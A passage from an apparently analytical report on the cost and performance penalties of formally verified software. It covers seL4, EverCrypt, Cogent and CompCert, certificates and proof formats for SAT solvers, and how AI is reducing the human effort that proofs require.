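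The published series understates the fall in cost per line because it uses a lower labor rate for seL4 than for the input/output kernel. seL4's $362 per line covers 22.7 person-years and about 8,700 lines, which implies roughly $139,000 per person-year. At the $300,000 per person-year that Gligor and colleagues give for the input/output kernel, seL4 would have cost about $780 per line.

However, seL4 comes to about $470 per line at the higher rate if the 9 person-years spent on reusable tools are left out, and the 8 person-years the group expected a similar kernel to take would come to about $280. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a paper by the defence contractor General Dynamics and members of the seL4 group, estimated that a repeat would cost about half as much as the original. Much of the drop after seL4 may therefore be the difference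 between a first attempt and a second. Ironclad's developers, for example, worked in Dafny, a programming language that already had a built-in verifier.

EverCrypt took little effort per line partly because of how the lines are counted. Its developers spent three person-years on design, code and proof, and about one more on infrastructure and testing. They wrote roughly 124,000 lines, including proofs, comments and blank lines. Tools turned these into 43,900 lines of C and assembly code, whereas seL4's programmers wrote their C by hand.

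Encryption routines are also unusually easy to prove correct. Published standards define exactly what each routine must compute. The routines also hardly interact, unlike the parts of a microkernel, so a change to one rarely breaks the proof of another. If the quadratic growth seen in seL4's proofs applies here too, the saving from independent parts could explain the gap between $362 and $40 even if the tools had not improved.

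Excluding seL4, EverCrypt and Tokeneer, the costs in the table range from under $100 to about $225 per line between 2009 and 2025, with no clear trend. But cost per line doesn't capture the improvement when the same money buys a stronger proof, and some of the later systems were harder to verify. IronFleet's proofs, for instance, cover liveness, meaning that the system eventually responds, as well as the correctness of its responses.

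The fairest comparison is between the two microkernels. Chen and Li report 1.5 person-years of verification for Atmosphere's 6,000 lines, while the proofs specific to seL4 took 11 person-years. Scaling seL4's figure by the square of the size gives

11 × (6,000 / 8,700)² ≈ 5.2 person-years

for a kernel as small as Atmosphere. The actual work was less than a third of that. Some of the difference may come from a simpler design, and some comes from trusting more software. A small proof checker confirms every step of seL4's proof, whereas Atmosphere's proof depends on a large automatic solver having no relevant bugs. Even so, this is better evidence of falling costs than the published series, because both teams proved that a microkernel matches its specification.

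### Letting a solver do the routine steps

The biggest change in how people wrote proofs was the use of automatic solvers, which spared them from writing out some proofs by hand. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*. It returns *a* if *a* > *b*, and *b* otherwise. The programmer states that the result must be at least as large as both numbers, and a tool turns this into a separate claim for each branch. In the second branch, the program returns *b*, so the solver has to prove that *b* ≥ *a*. It searches for a counterexample, which would need *a* > *b*. But the program only reaches this branch when *a* > *b* is false, so no counterexample exists.

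This kind of automation predates AI-written proofs. On Line 14, automatic provers proved about 92% of roughly 27,800 claims, and people proved the rest in about seven person-months. Solvers later made it practical to verify much more code. According to Project Everest (2025), its software has about 1.3 million lines of source code, and a full check uses a solver to prove around 622,000 claims. The full build takes about two hours on a server running 24 threads.

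People still have to supply the ideas that a solver can't find. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues note that even fully automated provers need substantial human input, such as invariants. Solvers can also fail on claims that look easy to a person, and the programmer then has to guess which hint would help.

Reasoning about memory was particularly hard for Project Everest. When a program changes one piece of data, the proof has to show that the others stay the same. This requires showing that no two pieces overlap in memory, which means 10 pairs to check for 5 pieces and 190 for 20. Everest's main language for low-level code left this reasoning to the solver, which often couldn't finish in a reasonable time if a program involved more than a few pieces. One team member needed over six months to verify a library for doubly linked lists, which seL4 uses for some of its queues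 and programmers learn to write in introductory courses.

The team then built a new language, Steel, with a logic for reasoning about separate pieces of memory. This logic handled much of what the solver had done badly. But moving all the existing code to Steel would have taken too much labour, so HACL\* stayed in the old language. Better tools mostly help new projects, because rewriting old proofs to use them takes so much work.

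### Ruling out errors and reusing proofs

Another way to save work is to use a programming language that makes certain errors impossible. In Rust, the language of Atmosphere, each piece of data has a single owner, and the compiler rejects ordinary programs that could change data while another part of the program is relying on it. The compiler does some of the work that took up much of seL4's proof. Project Everest expects Rust's guarantees to keep reducing the effort that proofs require.

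Reusing verified code also saves work. Curve25519 is a method that two computers can use to agree on a secret key. EverCrypt has two versions of it, one in portable C and one that uses special instructions on Intel processors. The versions do their basic arithmetic differently, but both meet the same specification, so the developers could write and verify the rest of the algorithm once for both.

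Project Everest took this further by proving general routines and having tools generate specialized versions. This does save effort, but the drop in effort per line exaggerates how much easier proofs became. Suppose a team verifies a 1,000-line routine, and a tool then produces four specialized versions of the same length. The team now has 4,000 verified lines for little more than the effort of verifying 1,000. The effort per line has fallen by almost three quarters, although the original proof was as hard as ever.

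A tool can also generate both the code and its proof from a specification. Project Everest's EverParse does this for parsers, the programs that read incoming data. An engineer describes the format of a message, and EverParse produces C code that accepts only messages in that format. Since 2021 Microsoft has used such code to check the outer layers of every network message entering or leaving the virtual machines in its Azure cloud service. Writing parsers is repetitive work with precise rules, so one tool can replace many separate proofs.

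### Cogent: generating the code and proof together

The seL4 group tried to apply this approach to a wider range of software with a language called Cogent. For seL4, programmers had translated the executable specification into C fairly mechanically, which suggested that a compiler could do the translation and prove it correct.

A Cogent program consists of functions that take values and return new ones without changing anything else. The compiler turns the program into C, produces a description of the program in the language of the proof software Isabelle, and generates a proof that the C matches the description. People then only have to prove that the description meets the specification.

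Copying data every time a function returned a new value would make such programs slow. Cogent avoids most of this copying by requiring programs to use certain values exactly once. A function that receives a block of memory under this rule must pass it on or release it, and no other part of the program can still be referring to the old contents. The compiler can therefore safely overwrite the block instead of copying it. The rule also catches memory that a programmer forgot to release and removes the need to prove that objects in memory don't overlap.

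The group wrote two file systems in Cogent and verified two operations of one of them, BilbyFs.

| | seL4 | BilbyFs operations |
|---|---|---|
| Code | C | Cogent |
| Lines of proof per line of code | over 20 | 15 |
| Proof effort per 100 lines | 1.65 person-months | 0.69 person-months |

The effort per line fell by 58%, but Klein and colleagues claim a saving of only a third to a half. They had not finished the file system's proof, and the remaining operations might have required new invariants. The two verified operations came to only 500 lines of Cogent. If effort per line rises with size, a piece that small would have taken less effort per line to verify in any language. The line counts may not be comparable either, because Cogent's wordy error handling makes programs longer.

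The step from seL4's executable specification to C took 3 of the 11 person-years of seL4-specific proof, so automating it would have saved roughly 27% of that effort. To save a third or a half, the compiler would have to take over more than that step. Cogent's designers intended it to do so, since Cogent programs are more abstract than seL4's executable specification.

Cogent's rules also limit what people can write in it. The original version had no loops or recursion and couldn't express data structures with several pointers to the same object. Programmers had to write those parts in C and verify them separately. The seL4 group's Gernot Heiser acknowledged in *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) that rewriting seL4 in Cogent would have pushed much of the kernel into C libraries, defeating the purpose. The language helped most with modular programs, which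 were already easier to verify.

### What a cost per line leaves out

A cost per line combines the work of building a program with the work of proving it correct, so it doesn't show how much the proof added. Few teams recorded what the same program would have cost without the proof. One older project, which developed a security product called the Standard Mail Guard for the US government, kept detailed time records. Between 1987 and 1992, the tasks required for formal assurance added about 58% to the cost of developing its security-critical software. That is far below the fivefold ratio for seL4, but the rules at the time required proofs about the design, not the code.

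The series also contains only finished systems. Project Everest set out in 2016 to verify the whole set of programs behind secure web connections. It never tackled the top layer, HTTPS, and it did not complete a machine-checked proof of the handshake, the opening exchange in which a browser and a server agree on keys. EverCrypt came from the part of the project that went well. The four person-years counted for EverCrypt exclude the work on the handshake and most of the work on F\*, the language it depends on, though improving F\* took a significant share of the project's resources.

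Project Everest also had an unusual team. Its original proposal listed 25 researchers and engineers with expertise in programming languages, verification, security and cryptography. The project says that devising its most efficient proof styles takes a high level of expertise. An ordinary software team could not expect to verify code with as little effort as EverCrypt took just by using the same tools.

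Most of these teams also wrote their programs with proof in mind. Existing software is usually harder to verify, because its programmers had no reason to keep the structure simple or write down what each part should do. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* describes proofs for two encryption routines as they appeared in a library Amazon already used. It reports that automatic solvers typically have trouble recovering the simpler ideas behind such code. Project Everest sometimes needed substantial effort just to discover what existing parts of Windows were supposed to do when it replaced them.

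Gligor and colleagues use a cost of $40 per line to estimate that a company could verify three security-critical components of 72,500 lines each for $8.7 million. At $225 per line, the same work would cost about $49 million. It could cost even more if the parts of each component interact as closely as a kernel's do, because each component is more than eight times as long as either kernel in the series.

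In 2016, Heiser was confident that within a few years verified software would cost no more than ordinary software. By 2025, Project Everest had shown that a team could maintain about a million lines of verified software and proofs, but the project still reported that writing proofs took considerable extra work.

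## How much speed and functionality does verified software give up?

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, but the kernel lost little speed where speed mattered most. Passing a message between two programs took about 10% longer than in a similar unverified kernel. Other losses were larger. The kernel's guaranteed response time to hardware was about eight times as long as its developers thought possible without the proof, and as of 2026 the proof still covers only a single processor core. Losses like these correspond to the accuracy a model loses when its outputs are optimized for checkability.

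### Passing a message

On a microkernel such as seL4, file systems and device drivers are ordinary programs, so a program has to send a message to another program to read a file. The speed of message passing therefore affects almost everything else. Engineers measure it in cycles of the processor's clock, each of which lasted about two billionths of a second on the board Klein and colleagues used.

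Most messages are short and go to a program that is already waiting for them. seL4 handles these with separate, hand-tuned code called the fastpath, which checks that the case is simple and, if not, hands over to the ordinary code. A call that took 1,522 cycles through the ordinary code took 220 through the fastpath.

Averaged over sending and replying, an early, unverified fastpath took 224 cycles. The proof then exposed a few rare cases that the code got wrong, and the extra checks needed to fix them raised the figure to 259. Further tuning brought the verified version down to 227. The group's fastest unverified version took 188, and OKL4 2.1, a related unverified kernel with a fastpath written in assembly code, took 206 on the same board. The overhead depends on which of these is the baseline:

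| Unverified baseline | Cycles | Overhead after the fixes (259 cycles) | Overhead after tuning (227 cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 before the proof | 224 | 16% | 1% |
| OKL4 2.1 | 206 | 26% | 10% |
| Fastest unverified seL4 | 188 | 38% | 21% |

The top row is misleading because the 224-cycle version was fast partly because it skipped checks it needed. A correct kernel needs those checks whether or not anyone proves it correct, so the 35 cycles the checks added aren't really verification overhead. The bottom row compares seL4 with itself, which is the right kind of comparison. But nobody has proved the 188-cycle version correct, and it could have flaws like those in the early version, so the true overhead may be less than 21%.

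The seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, says on its *Performance* page that the original aim was to be no more than 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. The verified version was almost exactly 10% slower than OKL4. The foundation now says seL4 is 2 to 10 times as fast as other microkernels on key benchmarks, though it acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce. Differences that large mostly reflect how the kernels are designed, so they don't show how much speed seL4 gave up to be verified.

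### The compiler's share

The tool that extended seL4's proof to the compiled machine code could check more functions when the compiler, GCC, optimized less. At GCC's optimization level 1, the tool could check every function in the original proof except those that control the hardware directly. At level 2, the usual level for seL4, it could check 214 of 266. Dropping to level 1 slowed the ordinary message code by 15% to 27% and the fastpath by 38%.

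The tool couldn't check the fastpath at either level because it contained special processor instructions that the tool didn't model. In 2014, a user who wanted the message-passing code fully checked would have had to turn the fastpath off and compile at level 1. A call would then have taken 1,782 cycles instead of 220, about eight times as long. Of the 52 functions that failed at level 2, 38 failed because they either controlled the hardware directly or had absorbed code from functions that did. Klein and colleagues attributed 13 of the other 14 failures to shortcomings in the tool that they expected to fix.

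Another option is to use a compiler that is itself verified, such as CompCert. According to its manual, code compiled with CompCert runs about 90% as fast as code compiled with GCC 11 at optimization level 1 on 64-bit Arm processors. *Formally verified compilation*, a page by AbsInt, which sells CompCert, reports that on typical embedded processors CompCert's code is 20% slower than GCC's at optimization level 3 and twice as fast as GCC's with optimization turned off.

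Unoptimized code is a realistic baseline for some engineers. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) describes a practice in avionics of disabling almost all compiler optimizations, because this makes the compiled code easier to approve for use in aircraft. Suppose a flight-control task takes 10 milliseconds when compiled that way. The verified compiler CompCert would cut it to about 5, whereas GCC at full optimization might cut it to a little over 4. If the team's regulator would never accept GCC's fully optimized code, switching to CompCert doubles the task's speed. Developers of less critical software can use GCC's full optimization, and the same paper notes that CompCert's moderate optimization puts them off.

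### Responding to hardware

When a network card receives data, it sends the processor an interrupt, a signal to stop and handle the data. seL4 doesn't respond to interrupts during most of its own work, so one that arrives then has to wait. Medical implants and aircraft controls may need a guaranteed limit on that wait.

Klein and colleagues calculated the limit by analysing the possible paths through the kernel's machine code. The longest stretch without a pause took at most 436 microseconds (millionths of a second), and handling the interrupt took at most 45 more, for a total of 481. The longest delay they saw in tests was 95 microseconds. The real worst case is between 95 and 481, because tests can miss a slow path, while for the calculation they assumed the worst wherever the processor's behaviour was uncertain.

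The researchers thought seL4 could reach about 60 microseconds without requiring a proof. Their analysis of QNX, a commercial real-time system, gave 41 microseconds. They accepted a limit about eight times what seemed achievable, which they round to an order of magnitude.

To reach 60 microseconds, the kernel would have to pause during long operations to check for waiting interrupts. These pauses are easy to program incorrectly. For example, when one program withdraws another's permission to send messages to a server, the kernel must delete every undelivered message sent under that permission, and the queue may be long. If the kernel pauses partway through, other programs can add or remove messages before it resumes, and it then has to find where it left off. It can't allocate new memory to record its progress, so it has to store that record inside the permission it is deleting.

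The proof must state exactly what is true of a half-cleared queue and show that every operation that might run during the pause keeps it true. None of this is necessary if the kernel always finishes clearing the queue before doing anything else, because no other program then encounters a half-cleared queue. Klein and colleagues expected most of the extra invariants that pausing requires to be difficult and laborious to prove.

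They also doubted that unverified systems with much lower limits were safe. Such a system needs code at least as complicated as the code they had avoided, and has no proof to catch mistakes. If they are right, some of an unverified system's speed comes from bugs nobody has found yet, as it did in the 224-cycle fastpath.

The proof was only partly responsible for long delays. The first analysis gave a worst case of around one second, because in several places the programmers had not followed their own design for pausing. They adopted uninterrupted operation partly to help the proof, but earlier kernels in the same family had already used it to make typical operations fast.

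Today's seL4 kernel has no sound limit on its worst-case execution time (WCET). In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) explain that the old analysis became meaningless as the kernel changed, and that Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings it relied on. As a result, seL4 lost its hard real-time guarantee, around 2017 according to the timeline in their slides. They can now analyse the whole kernel on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, but only with placeholder timings, so their result of 21 million cycles is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. They expect to have sound timings for one processor in early 2027, and some loops may still need additional pauses.

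### More than one core

Most computers now have several processor cores, which can run the kernel at the same time. If two cores each carry out ten steps on shared data, the steps can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof has to cover all of them. On a single core that doesn't pause, the steps of each operation can run in only one order.

The seL4 developers dealt with this by leaving multicore out of the proof. Users can run a multicore version of the kernel without the proof, but the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* lists it among the unverified configurations in which people have found defects. An earlier attempt to verify a multicore version stalled, and Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification* describes the project as on hold and looking for funding.

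The current plan is to verify a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel with its own share of the machine. Each copy behaves much like the single-core kernel, so the existing proofs should remain useful. In a talk on the plan, Lewis (2024) counted more than a million lines of proof and set a goal of reusing as many as possible. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that the work is in progress. The seL4 Foundation plans to finish it in the third quarter of 2028, 19 years after the original proof (*Development Roadmap*).

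A multikernel may itself be somewhat slower, because programs on different cores no longer share one kernel. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) lists a talk comparing its performance with the shared kernel's. Another talk describes a prototype that runs the kernel on one core and forwards requests to it from the others. That would avoid most of the interleaving, but busy programs might have to queue for that core.

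### A feature that waited eight years

Some systems run critical and less critical programs on the same processor. Giving the critical program top priority can make the system lose network data, because that program may hold the processor too long. A version of seL4 called MCS, for "mixed-criticality systems", lets designers give each program a budget of processor time. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 microseconds in every 10, which caps it at 20% of the processor.

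The developers published the MCS design in 2018, but the proof that its code is correct was not finished until June 2026, and only for RISC-V. A version for 64-bit Arm will follow, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Before June 2026, users could not have both time budgets and a verified kernel. The size of the proof and a lack of funding both delayed it. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the foundation announces that one donation has paid for the framework of the proof and asks for more funding to complete it.

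The feature itself slows some operations. On the foundation's RISC-V board, sending a simple signal to another program takes 1,188 cycles in the standard kernel and 3,952 in the MCS version, although calls take almost the same time in both (735 and 737). On the other boards, signals slow down by 7% to 42%. Comparing the verified MCS kernel with an older unverified one would therefore combine the slowdown from time budgets with any slowdown from verification.

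### Memory and the C language

seL4's developers also kept memory allocation simple. An ordinary kernel sets memory aside for itself when a program asks it for something. seL4 never does. A program that wants the kernel to keep track of a new thread, for example, has to hand over some of its own memory for the purpose. This makes extra work for programmers but simplifies the proof, since most kernel operations can't fail for lack of memory.

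The developers chose this design mainly to keep programs isolated from each other, so it shouldn't count as functionality lost to verification. The kernel has no general supply of memory for a hostile program to use up. The design is still in place in 2026, and Heiser presents it as one of seL4's strengths.

The restrictions on C were more clearly for the proof. The programmers couldn't take the address of a local variable, call a function through a pointer or use "goto" statements. Klein and colleagues don't report how much these rules slowed the kernel. Kernel developers usually write fastpaths in assembly, but the proof tools required C. The group repeatedly inspected the compiler's output and adjusted the source until the C ran as fast as the best hand-written assembly.

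Newer tools require fewer concessions. In a 2026 presentation, the developers of Lean describe the verification of SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, which the company's engineers are rewriting in Rust. The team verifies the code as the engineers write it, without restricting them to a special subset for proofs, and adapts the proofs when someone adds an optimization for a particular processor. The tool that makes this practical handles "safe" Rust, in which the compiler already rules out many memory errors.

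Code that manipulates memory in complicated ways is still difficult to verify. Fast network code, for example, often makes many small changes through pointers to overlapping stretches of memory. Another abstract from the 2026 seL4 summit describes a verified implementation of UDP, a basic network protocol. Alain Kägi, who verified it, had to analyse the overlaps by hand and restructure some of the code, but he reports preserving its performance.

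### When the verified version is faster

A proof can also speed up a program by showing that some of its work is unnecessary. For example, before the seL4 kernel reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. Searching every permission in the system could take thousands of comparisons. Instead, seL4 keeps its permissions in a tree, and an invariant guarantees that any permission to something inside a block descends from the permission for the block itself. If the block's permission has no descendants, nothing inside the block can still be in use, so the kernel needs only one comparison.

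An unverified kernel could use the same shortcut, and its programmers might be right to do so. But the argument that it is safe depends on a chain of invariants about the whole kernel, and a later change anywhere could break one of them. A cautious programmer therefore keeps the search unless there is a proof that will show when an invariant has been broken.

The compiler's method of packing several small values into one machine word was unpredictable, so the seL4 group wrote a tool that generates the packing code and a proof that it is correct. On Arm processors, the generated code was smaller and faster than the compiler's version.

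The clearest measured case outside kernels is SampCert, which generates random noise for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without revealing any individual's data. Small errors in the noise can destroy the privacy guarantee, and attackers have broken it by exploiting the rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic. SampCert has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof, and Amazon uses it in its Clean Rooms service. According to Lean's developers, it generates one common kind of noise more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, an unverified library. They don't break down the speedup, so some of it may come from differences in programming language or tuning effort.

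### Why the last optimizations stay unproved

Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental reason they couldn't verify the optimizations behind the 188-cycle fastpath, but they weren't sure it would be worth the effort.

Suppose a system makes 100,000 calls a second on the team's 532-megahertz board. Using the fastpath instead of the ordinary code saves about 1,300 cycles per call, or 24% of the processor's time. That saving easily justifies the roughly five person-months one engineer spent verifying the fastpath. Cutting the fastpath from 227 cycles to 188 would save only another 0.7% of the processor's time. The optimizations needed are also specific to particular processors, so the team might have to redo the proof for the next one.

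Optimizing the kernel takes more proof work now that it has been verified for more processors. Proofcraft, the company that now does much of the verification, points out in its roadmap slides that any optimization of the kernel's code requires updating the proofs for every verified configuration, so an improvement that justifies the proof work for one processor may not justify it for four.

The larger losses have a similar cause, though the proofs are much harder. Pausing the kernel and running it on multiple cores both let other code run while the kernel's data is half-changed, which multiplies the situations a proof must cover. The developers could have made the kernel respond faster to interrupts if they had been willing to do the extra proofs, and they are now doing them for multicore. Message passing had little overhead because they had already proved a fast design for it.

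## What does it cost to attach a proof to every single answer?

seL4's developers proved the kernel correct once, for every message it will ever pass. Other programs justify their answers one at a time, as a language model has to. With each answer they output a certificate, which lets a simple program confirm that answer without trusting the software that produced it. For some problems the certificate costs almost nothing. For the programs known as SAT solvers, producing and checking certificates has added between 30% and 180% to the running time, and for several years the rules about certificates kept some useful methods out of the field's main contest.

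### Two tables and an odd ring

Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables, red and green, so that no two guests who have quarrelled sit together. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses the abstract version of this problem, which is to colour the points of a graph with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours.

A program can seat one guest at the red table, everyone that guest has quarrelled with at the green table, everyone those guests have quarrelled with at the red table, and so on. If this works, the seating plan is the certificate. The checker confirms that each quarrel on the list is between guests at different tables.

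If two guests at the same table turn out to have quarrelled, no plan exists. The certificate is then a ring of an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. The tables would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. To find the ring, the program only has to record whose quarrel determined each guest's table. It traces these quarrels from both guests back to the first guest. Because the two sit at the same table, their trails are both even or both odd in length, so their combined length is even. The quarrel between the two guests closes the ring and makes its length odd.

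A few lines of code can check either certificate, and they will reject a wrong answer no matter what bug in the seating program produced it. Soundness requires only that an odd ring rules out a plan. The user doesn't need to know the theorem that every impossible case contains an odd ring. That theorem guarantees completeness, which means the program can always find a certificate.

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 algorithms like this. They also proved that any program with a formal correctness proof can output a weaker kind of certificate with at most a constant-factor slowdown. But they call that construction artificial, and for many problems nobody had yet found a natural certificate.

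### Why "no" takes a long proof

A SAT solver decides whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Engineers use SAT solvers to verify computer chips, among other things. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several things to hold. Here is a formula with four clauses:

- *a* or *b*
- *a* or not *b*
- not *a* or *b*
- not *a* or not *b*

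A formula's solution is its own certificate, because a checker can substitute the values and test each clause. This formula has no solution. Trying all four combinations of values would prove that, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations.

Solvers save work by recording what each dead end rules out. If *a* is false, the first clause forces *b* to be true and the second forces it to be false. So *a* must be true, and the solver adds "*a*" as a new clause. The last two clauses now contradict each other, so the formula has no solution. The proof consists of the new clauses in order, ending with a contradiction. To check a new clause, the checker assumes it is false and follows the forced values until they conflict.

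For hard problems, these lists can be enormous. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains such a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they can't. A computer can check an example of such a division for the numbers up to 7,824 in a second, but the proof that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

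Finding the proof took about 35,000 hours of processor time, and checking it took 16,000. The compressed proof still filled 14 terabytes, too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours. They describe proofs from SAT solvers as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, which makes this another checkable result without a legible proof.

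Their checker could have had bugs. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check using a formally verified program. Converting the proof into a more detailed format for this check more than doubled its size, to 389 terabytes. Conversion and checking together took 3,479 processor days, or about 83,000 hours. This was more than twice the time Heule and colleagues had needed to solve the problem, though the comparison is rough because the machines differed.

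### How much each line should explain

Checking can be this slow because a proof in DRAT, the standard format since 2014, doesn't record which earlier clauses justify each new one. It lists only the new clauses and the old ones to discard, so the checker has to search for the justifying clauses, repeating much of the solver's work. A newer format, LRAT, includes them. *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021) reports that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem, whereas checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time. It proposes a compromise called FRAT, in which the solver can list the justifying clauses for some steps and omit them for others.

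Solvers used to produce LRAT proofs by converting DRAT ones, so somebody still had to pay for the search. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, modified a leading solver to write LRAT directly. They compared the formats on 127 problems with no solution:

| Format | Lines that name the clauses they rely on | Average time added by proof and checking |
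|---|---|---|
| DRAT | none | 180% |
| FRAT | some | 125% |
| LRAT | all | 30% |

A problem that takes an hour to solve would take 2 hours 48 minutes to solve and certify with DRAT, but 1 hour 18 minutes with LRAT. Writing the more detailed LRAT proof slowed the solver by about 5% compared with writing DRAT. The solver already has the reason each clause follows, so recording it takes much less work than rediscovering it. The programming effort was also small, taking about two months as part of a master's project.

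Some waste is unavoidable because a solver has to record every clause before it's clear which ones the proof will need. Pollitt and colleagues' tool for removing unnecessary clauses often shrank proofs to between a third and a half of their original size, and shrank some by 99%. The solver also has to keep the log before the answer is known, and if the answer is "yes", the whole log is useless.

Storage is less of a problem when the checker runs alongside the solver. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in a plane, with no three in a line, include the corners of an empty hexagon. Its solver sent each line of the proof straight to a verified checker, which added little time and avoided large files. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), a post by a research group in Karlsruhe, reports that when many processors work together, using a formally verified checker instead of an unverified one adds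 less than 20% to the running time.

Optimization problems are still slow to certify, because the solver has to prove that no better solution exists. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) measured a solver that tries to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Writing the proof added a median of 19% to the solving time, but one problem in ten took more than 4.6 times as long. Checking the proof took a median of 43 times as long as solving, which the paper describes as too slow for practical use. The researchers had not tried to make checking faster, so this figure could fall.

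Cryptographic proofs that a computer ran a program correctly, by contrast, take very little computation to check but a great deal to produce. According to the Ethereum Foundation, checking such a proof for a block of transactions takes a couple of milliseconds. But in a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, the computer scientist Justin Thaler estimated that producing a proof in early 2025 took close to a million times as much work as running the program. At that rate, proving one second of computation would take the same processor more than 11 days. Thaler saw no real change from a year earlier, but he expected a few systems to get down to 100,000 times within the year and thought 10,000 times was possible within two. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to language models. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced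 an answer, but not that the answer is right.

### What the competition's rules shut out

The SAT Competition, where developers compare their solvers, has gradually become stricter about proofs. Its 2011 rules did not require proofs of "no" answers in the main track. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) says that the tracks devoted to such answers began requiring proofs in 2013. In 2014 a few proofs exceeded the local storage limit of 100 gigabytes. By 2016 the main track also required DRAT proofs, according to *DRAT proofs for XOR reasoning* (2016).

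This was a problem for solvers that reason about parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even. If an odd number of *a*, *b* and *c* are true, and an odd number of *b*, *c* and *d* are true, such a solver can add the two conditions to conclude that *a* and *d* have the same value. But DRAT proofs consist of clauses, and stating directly that an odd number of *k* variables are true takes 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> clauses, which is 4 for three variables and 524,288 for twenty. Parity conditions appeared in 71% of the application problems at the 2014 competition, but that figure doesn't measure how often parity reasoning would have helped.

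Counting was difficult to express too. Eleven letters can't go into ten boxes that hold one letter each, and a solver that can count can determine this immediately. But a proof that uses only the kind of clause solvers normally learn grows exponentially with the number of boxes.

The remaining technique, symmetry breaking, avoids searching equivalent possibilities twice. In the Pythagorean problem, swapping the two groups turns any solution into another solution, so Heule and colleagues could halve the possibilities by requiring the number 2,520 to be in the first group. This requirement doesn't follow from the formula, since a solution could have 2,520 in the second group. The checker therefore has to confirm that if any solution exists, one with 2,520 in the first group does too. Heule and colleagues expressed this single swap in DRAT but called it tricky, and many problems have far more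 symmetries.

DRAT can in principle express all this reasoning, but developers had no efficient general way to do it. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) reports that solvers relying on these techniques therefore could not enter the main track.

### How a richer format let them back in

The same paper uses a format called VeriPB, whose lines are inequalities instead of clauses. If a true variable counts as 1 and a false one as 0, "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* ≥ 1. For the letters, eleven inequalities say that each letter is in at least one box, and ten say that each box holds at most one letter. Adding up the first group shows that the total is at least 11, and adding up the second shows that it is at most 10, a contradiction that completes the proof.

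In 2022 VeriPB's developers extended it to general symmetry breaking. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* tested the extension with BreakID, a tool that finds symmetries and adds conditions to break them. With BreakID, a solver finished 721 problems, and the checker confirmed 671 of the results. The other 50 checks ran out of time or memory. The solver could not have solved 84 of these problems without symmetry breaking, and the checker confirmed 81 of those results.

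The 2023 SAT Competition accepted VeriPB proofs, but it counted a "no" answer as unsolved if the checker ran out of time. Solvers had 5,000 seconds per problem and checkers had 45,000. BreakID-Kissat, which used symmetry breaking, finished far down the official ranking. In *The Results of SAT Competition 2023*, Balyo, Heule and colleagues (2023) also ranked the solvers with checker timeouts counted as solved, and gave BreakID-Kissat a special prize on that basis.

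Researchers then worked on reducing the overhead of the proofs. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) extends VeriPB so that logging slows symmetry breaking by at most a constant factor, and reports much faster checking. In *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT*, Anders, Codel and Heule (2026) instead keep proofs short by fixing only the values of single variables, as Heule and colleagues did with 2,520. They built this method into Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool.

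In July 2026, Satsuma combined with the solver Kissat won the competition's main track, solving 276 problems, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). The track still required proofs, and a single incorrect one led to disqualification. SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026) lists the accepted proof formats, which include VeriPB's. Satsuma is also newer than BreakID, so lower proof overhead may not be the only reason it did better.

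Peter Lammich, who develops proof checkers, notes that a format even simpler than DRAT was enough for all the top solvers of recent years except 2023. But solvers that needed richer proofs either couldn't enter or lost credit when their proofs took too long to check, so we can't tell from past winners how much capability the old rules excluded. Prover-verifier training could likewise steer a model away from a sound method that its verifier can't check. With a better proof format, the SAT competition could allow symmetry breaking again without relaxing its checks.

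## How far has AI lowered the cost of proof?

AI has greatly reduced the human work that proofs require. In 2026, two researchers working with AI agents proved an operating-system kernel correct in 102 days, whereas the proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. But AI has also greatly reduced the work of writing ordinary code, and there is little sign so far that proving a program correct takes less work relative to writing it than it did before.

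### Cheaper, or cheaper than code?

Verification burden is the cost of proving a program correct divided by the cost of writing it with only basic testing. Suppose a team spends $10,000 writing a program and $50,000 proving it correct, a burden of 5. If AI cuts those costs to $100 and $500, the burden is still 5. If AI instead cuts the cost of writing to $10 and the cost of proof to $500, the burden rises to 50, even though the proof costs far less than before.

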